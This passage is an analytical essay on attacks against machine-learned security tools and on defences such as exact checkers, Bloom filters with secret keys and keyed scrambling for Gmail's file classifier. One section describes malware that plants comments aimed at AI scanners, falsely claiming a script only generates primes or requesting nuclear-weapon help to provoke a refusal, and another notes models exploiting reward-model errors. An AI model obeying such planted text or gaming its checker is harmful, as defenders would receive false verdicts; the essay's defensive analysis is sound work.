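Attackers can also use expertise in place of computation. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries. The third-place team needed 608 but was the first to submit a solution. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject.

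Attackers of intrusion detectors are in a weaker position because they usually can't see or query the model, and they can't change one property of network traffic without affecting others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that the most practical attack is to make changes that require no knowledge of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical when the model keeps changing.

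Many security tools now ask a language model to examine suspicious files, so attackers can try to mislead these tools simply by adding text to a file. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a malicious script with a two-line comment telling AI systems that the script only generated prime numbers. At least four other groups or individuals copied the comment into nine more scripts. Fetterman studied 84 malware samples that contained text aimed at AI systems, and the best techniques influenced the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

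ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes another version, which a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine in 2026. The group included a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon, apparently hoping an AI scanner would refuse to read further. Fetterman points out that such text is always detectable because it has to be readable. But a defender still has to recognise it, and an attacker can reword it with almost no effort.

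### When an attack pays

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers should measure attacks by what they cost, including people's time. Suppose an attacker spends C dollars to find an exploit and then uses it N times before the defender stops it. Each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability s and brings in g if it succeeds. The attack pays if:

- N · (s · g − c) > C

If an exploit costs $50,000 to find and each successful attempt earns $10, an attacker whose attempts are free and always succeed has to use it more than 5,000 times to make a profit before the defender retrains the model. If only half of the attempts succeed and each attempt requires a new $1 account, the number rises to 12,500. If each account costs $5 instead, the attacker can't make a profit with any number of attempts.

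The defender can reduce N by checking a random sample of the model's decisions. If the defender checks a fraction f of them, an attacker can expect to use the exploit about 1/f times before a check finds it. If the attacker makes r attempts a day and the repair takes T days, then roughly:

- N = 1/f + r · T

Suppose the defender checks one decision in a thousand and needs a week to retrain, and each use of an exploit earns the attacker $10. An attacker who makes 200 attempts a day gets about 2,400 uses, worth $24,000, and loses money on a $50,000 exploit. At 10,000 attempts a day, the same attacker gets about 71,000 uses and makes a profit of about $660,000. The attacker therefore benefits from using an exploit as fast as possible, and limiting the number of attempts per day helps the defender even if the model is no better.

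Several conditions therefore favour a learned model:

- Each failure is worth little to the attacker. In the earlier example of a bank that makes $10,000 payments, five successes would be enough to recover $50,000.
- Failures come to light quickly. A cardholder will usually complain about a fraudulent charge, but nobody complains about a spy who copies files.
- The defender updates the model often, and old exploits stop working when it does.
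- Attackers can't make many attempts or see the results clearly. In Facebook's spam system, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, the first layers block large-scale attacks, and the response combines several layers and arrives after a delay.
- People review the decisions that matter most. If a person has to approve every payment above $1,000, a model's error can't cost more than that.

Retraining helps less than the formula implies if attackers can adapt an old exploit with little effort. In Go, adapting an older ring attack to a repaired version of KataGo took about an eighth as much computation as training the original attack. If the attacker in the example can adapt a $50,000 exploit for $5,000, they need only 500 successes in the next round.

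AI can also make the first exploit cheaper. If an AI agent finds it for $500, the attacker needs only 50 successes at $10 each to recover the cost. So far, cheaper development has not made every attack effective. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that only 12 of 405 malware samples linked to AI reached computers in real use.

The formula also assumes that the attacker wants money. A government that wants to read a minister's email may spend millions to succeed once, and the harm to the victim can be far greater than the attacker's gain.

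### Is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations have little immediate need for a robust model. They compare an ordinary model with accuracy A to a robust one that is less accurate by z, when a fraction p of inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when:

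- z = p · A

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate when not attacked, and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even if training it takes no extra computation. In practice, adversarial training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about costs. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary error, since a borrower who defaults by accident may still repay, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If an attack costs r times as much, the break-even point becomes:

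- z = r · p · A / (1 − p + r · p)

If r is 10 in the same example, a robust model with an accuracy of only 86.3% is good enough.

Real robust models are also much weaker than those in the calculation. The best robust classifier for CIFAR-10 gets about 74% of attacked images right. If robustness lowers accuracy on ordinary images by six percentage points, as in one of the experiments above, and all errors are equally harmful, such a classifier is worthwhile only if attacks make up more than about 7.5% of inputs.

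More seriously, the calculation treats p as fixed. Attackers will make more attempts if the model is easy to fool and each success is profitable, so an organisation can't rely on the attack rate it saw before anyone had found an exploit. Raff and colleagues accept part of this point. They expect that as other defences improve, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option, and they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

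Until then, they recommend safeguards outside the model. A company can require a credit card or a registered key to use the model, add handwritten rules, retrain the model regularly and have people check a random sample of the model's decisions. To stop tampering with training data, it can attach a digital signature to each example and its label. The tax office could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key for signing invoices. Checking a signature is an exact test of whether the sender holds the key, whereas face recognition only estimates whether two pictures show the same person.

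In the case studies, robust training helped most when attackers could study the model itself. This happens when thieves have stolen it or when, as with antivirus software, the company has to install it on customers' computers. Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for three kinds of organisation:

- governments and their suppliers, because hostile states can afford to try many kinds of attack at once
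- banks and other institutions where a single success is very valuable
- companies whose models many other businesses build into their own products

They advise these organisations to list their models and the plausible attacks on each, make the models at highest risk more robust, and change the surrounding procedures. They used their own judgement to estimate how likely each kind of attack is. They consider attacks by someone with full knowledge of the model impractical against the average company, but the published version of Magika had the same parameters as the one in Gmail.

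### Handwritten software has exploitable errors too

In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, fixed two flaws that let attackers run programs on a server without logging in. The flaws had been there for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Researchers had found several bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026, the security firm Calif used AI to help build working exploits.

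*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first exploitation attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fix, and that mass activity began soon after the fix. Many servers were still running outdated versions. Whittaker concludes that the world largely avoided a wave of mass website hacks, but the case shows that ordinary code can also contain rare errors that an adversary can find and use repeatedly.

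The differences appear when someone tries to repair the error. Suppose the program in the garage receiver accepts a counter that is greater than or equal to the stored one, when it should accept only a greater one. A programmer who sees a replay succeed can trace it to one comparison and replace "greater or equal" with "greater". The change affects only pairs with equal counters, and anyone can read the new line and confirm that it is right for every pair.

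When a learned model makes a mistake, its developers can record the input that triggered it, but no line of code contains the error because all of the model's parameters together produce the answer. Even for the Go program KataGo, whose failures follow a clear pattern, researchers have only a hypothesis about the cause.

The usual way to fix a model's failure is to train it on examples of that failure, but this may also change its answers to other inputs. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes this as a basic difference from patching software. A detector that has learned to resist disguised malware may become worse at recognising ordinary malware. When Nasr and colleagues trained a file classifier to withstand ten changed bytes, its accuracy on normal files fell from 99% to 97%, and training it to withstand 15 reduced its accuracy to below 90%.

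Showing that the repair worked is also harder. The developers can repeat the original attack, but a slightly different one may still succeed, as the new ring attacks did in Go. A certificate for an image classifier covers only small changes to one image. In conventional software, a programmer can often remove a whole class of errors. The fix for SQL injection does this, and some programming languages make certain memory errors impossible.

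Large programs seldom get such thorough treatment, though. Fadilpašić's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (2026) reported another serious flaw within days of the PHP fixes. Repairing one error didn't show that the rest of the code was safe. The fix also didn't reach every server immediately. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had installed it. A company that runs a learned model on its own servers can replace it for all users at once, although it could do the same with ordinary code.

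An organisation that replaces a learned model with a large, hastily written program may gain nothing. Ordinary code has a clear advantage when it is short enough to check and someone can state exactly what it should do.

### Letting an exact checker decide

A learned system can propose answers without being exact if a separate program accepts only those that pass an exact test. This works when checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

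The prime number classifier from the first section shows the benefit. Most of the numbers it labelled as prime were not, so it can't be relied on to decide whether a number is prime. But someone looking for a prime could use it to choose candidates and then run an exact test on each one. The reported error rates imply that about one number in 15 was prime, so the classifier would reduce the average number of exact tests per prime from about 15 to about four. If an adversary causes the classifier to label a non-prime as prime, the exact test will reject that number.

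In 2026, AI systems wrote many proofs in formal languages, and a program called a proof checker confirmed that each step followed from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The part of the checker that has to be correct can be small. The AI may make thousands of mistakes, but they only waste time, because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step.

The guarantee covers only the statement given to the checker. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the garage receiver is secure but writes "greater or equal" in the formal requirement. The checker will accept a correct proof that the receiver meets that requirement, and the thief will still get in. Similarly, in 1989 Needham and two colleagues used a formal logic to analyse the 1978 protocol he had co-designed. They missed its most famous flaw because their method assumed that all participants were honest, and the attack that Gavin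 Lowe published in 1995 requires a dishonest one.

The checker must also be correct, because a system trained to get answers accepted will tend to exploit any error in it, as language models exploit errors in a reward model.

An adversary can still cause harm by preventing the learned system from finding an acceptable answer, so the design is safest when rejecting an answer does no damage. A mathematician can wait another day for a proof, but a self-driving car that rejects every proposed steering command needs a simple fallback, such as braking, which may itself be dangerous.

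An exact check can often cover only part of the task, as in CaMeL. For example, a hospital's software can reject any dose of a drug above a fixed maximum, but a learned model could still recommend the wrong dose below that limit.

### Secret randomness

Another approach keeps the errors but prevents the adversary from choosing inputs that cause them. The clearest example is a *Bloom filter*, a compact record of which items are in a set. A browser could use one to store a list of dangerous web addresses. It works as follows:

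1. Start with a row of bits, all set to 0, with ten bits for each address on the list.
2. For each address, calculate seven positions in the row using seven *hash functions*, which turn any text into a number that looks random. Set the bits at those positions to 1.
3. To look up an address, calculate its seven positions. If any of those bits is 0, the address is definitely not on the list. If all seven are 1, the filter answers that it is.

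The filter never misses an address on the list, but it sometimes gives a false alarm, because other addresses may have set the same seven bits. The probability for a random address is:

- (1 − e^(−0.7))⁷, or about 0.8%

An adversary who knows the hash functions and has a copy of the row can search for false alarms on their own computer and will find one after about 120 tries on average. An adversary who can add addresses to the list could choose ones that set as many new bits as possible, which would make false alarms more common for everyone.

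To prevent this, the owner can scramble every address with a secret key before calculating its positions. Without the key, no feasible calculation can distinguish the scrambled addresses from random ones, so an adversary can't predict which bits an address will use. Any new address then has about a 0.8% chance of causing a false alarm, however carefully the adversary chooses it. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2015) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, this holds even when the adversary can see the answers to earlier lookups.

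The key makes the adversary's input behave like a random one, so the average error rate again applies to it. Fresh random values do the same for the Miller–Rabin primality test. The errors still exist, and an adversary who finds one by trial can use it repeatedly. Designers often check each alarm against the full list, so a false alarm wastes only a little time.

Google has tried something similar for the file classifier in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues first tested simpler forms of secrecy. When the defender kept the parameters secret and the attacker trained one substitute model, attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% against the published model. But with more substitutes, the attack worked almost as well as it did with the real model. Hiding which parts of the file the model reads also failed against an attacker with enough computing power.

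The defence that Google adopted uses AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles data in several rounds. Magika reads 1,536 bytes from a file. The defended version divides them into 96 blocks, scrambles each with one round of AES and a secret key, and gives the result to a network trained on data scrambled with the same key. This adds less than a microsecond per file. Nasr and colleagues attacked this defence by training 512 substitute networks with different keys and looking for changes that fooled them all. Even with 50 changed bytes, only 20% of attacks succeeded.

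This is a big improvement, but it has no proof like the one for Bloom filters. More rounds of AES would hide the original bytes better, but they greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy. The scrambling must preserve some of the similarity between files, because a classifier has to give similar files similar answers, and an attacker may be able to exploit that similarity. A Bloom filter doesn't have this weakness because it only has to recognise exact copies and can treat two similar addresses as unrelated. Someone who obtains the key or can test enough files on the real system could also get past the classifier. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to make it strong enough that it was no longer the weakest part of Gmail's defences.

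### When nobody can test the answer exactly

Neither approach can guarantee a correct judgment of whether a message is abusive. "I'll be outside your house at eight" may be a friend offering a lift or a stalker making a threat. The answer depends on who sent it, their history with the recipient and how the recipient understands it. People who know all of this may still disagree. A checker would need an exact definition of abuse, but any such definition would only approximate what abuse is, and abusers could get around it.

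Secrecy doesn't help much either. Abusers can send messages to their own second account and see which ones arrive. They can also invent code words that recipients recognize as abusive before any training example contains them.

Rewording an insult also takes only a few seconds, so C is close to zero, and the sender may be satisfied if one version gets through. A platform therefore can't expect a better classifier to make abuse too much work. It can still use one to remove the large volume of abuse that nobody has bothered to disguise. Recipients' reports provide fast feedback, and if the classifier removes a harmless joke, a person can restore it.

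For the most serious cases, the platform can replace the question with one that code can answer exactly. It can't reliably tell whether a message is a threat, but it can check whether the recipient has blocked the sender, whether the two have ever been in contact, and how many strangers a new account has written to that day. Requiring the recipient's permission for messages from strangers will stop some welcome ones. But a stalker needs to get only one message through, and this rule stops every unapproved message from a stranger's account, however it is worded.
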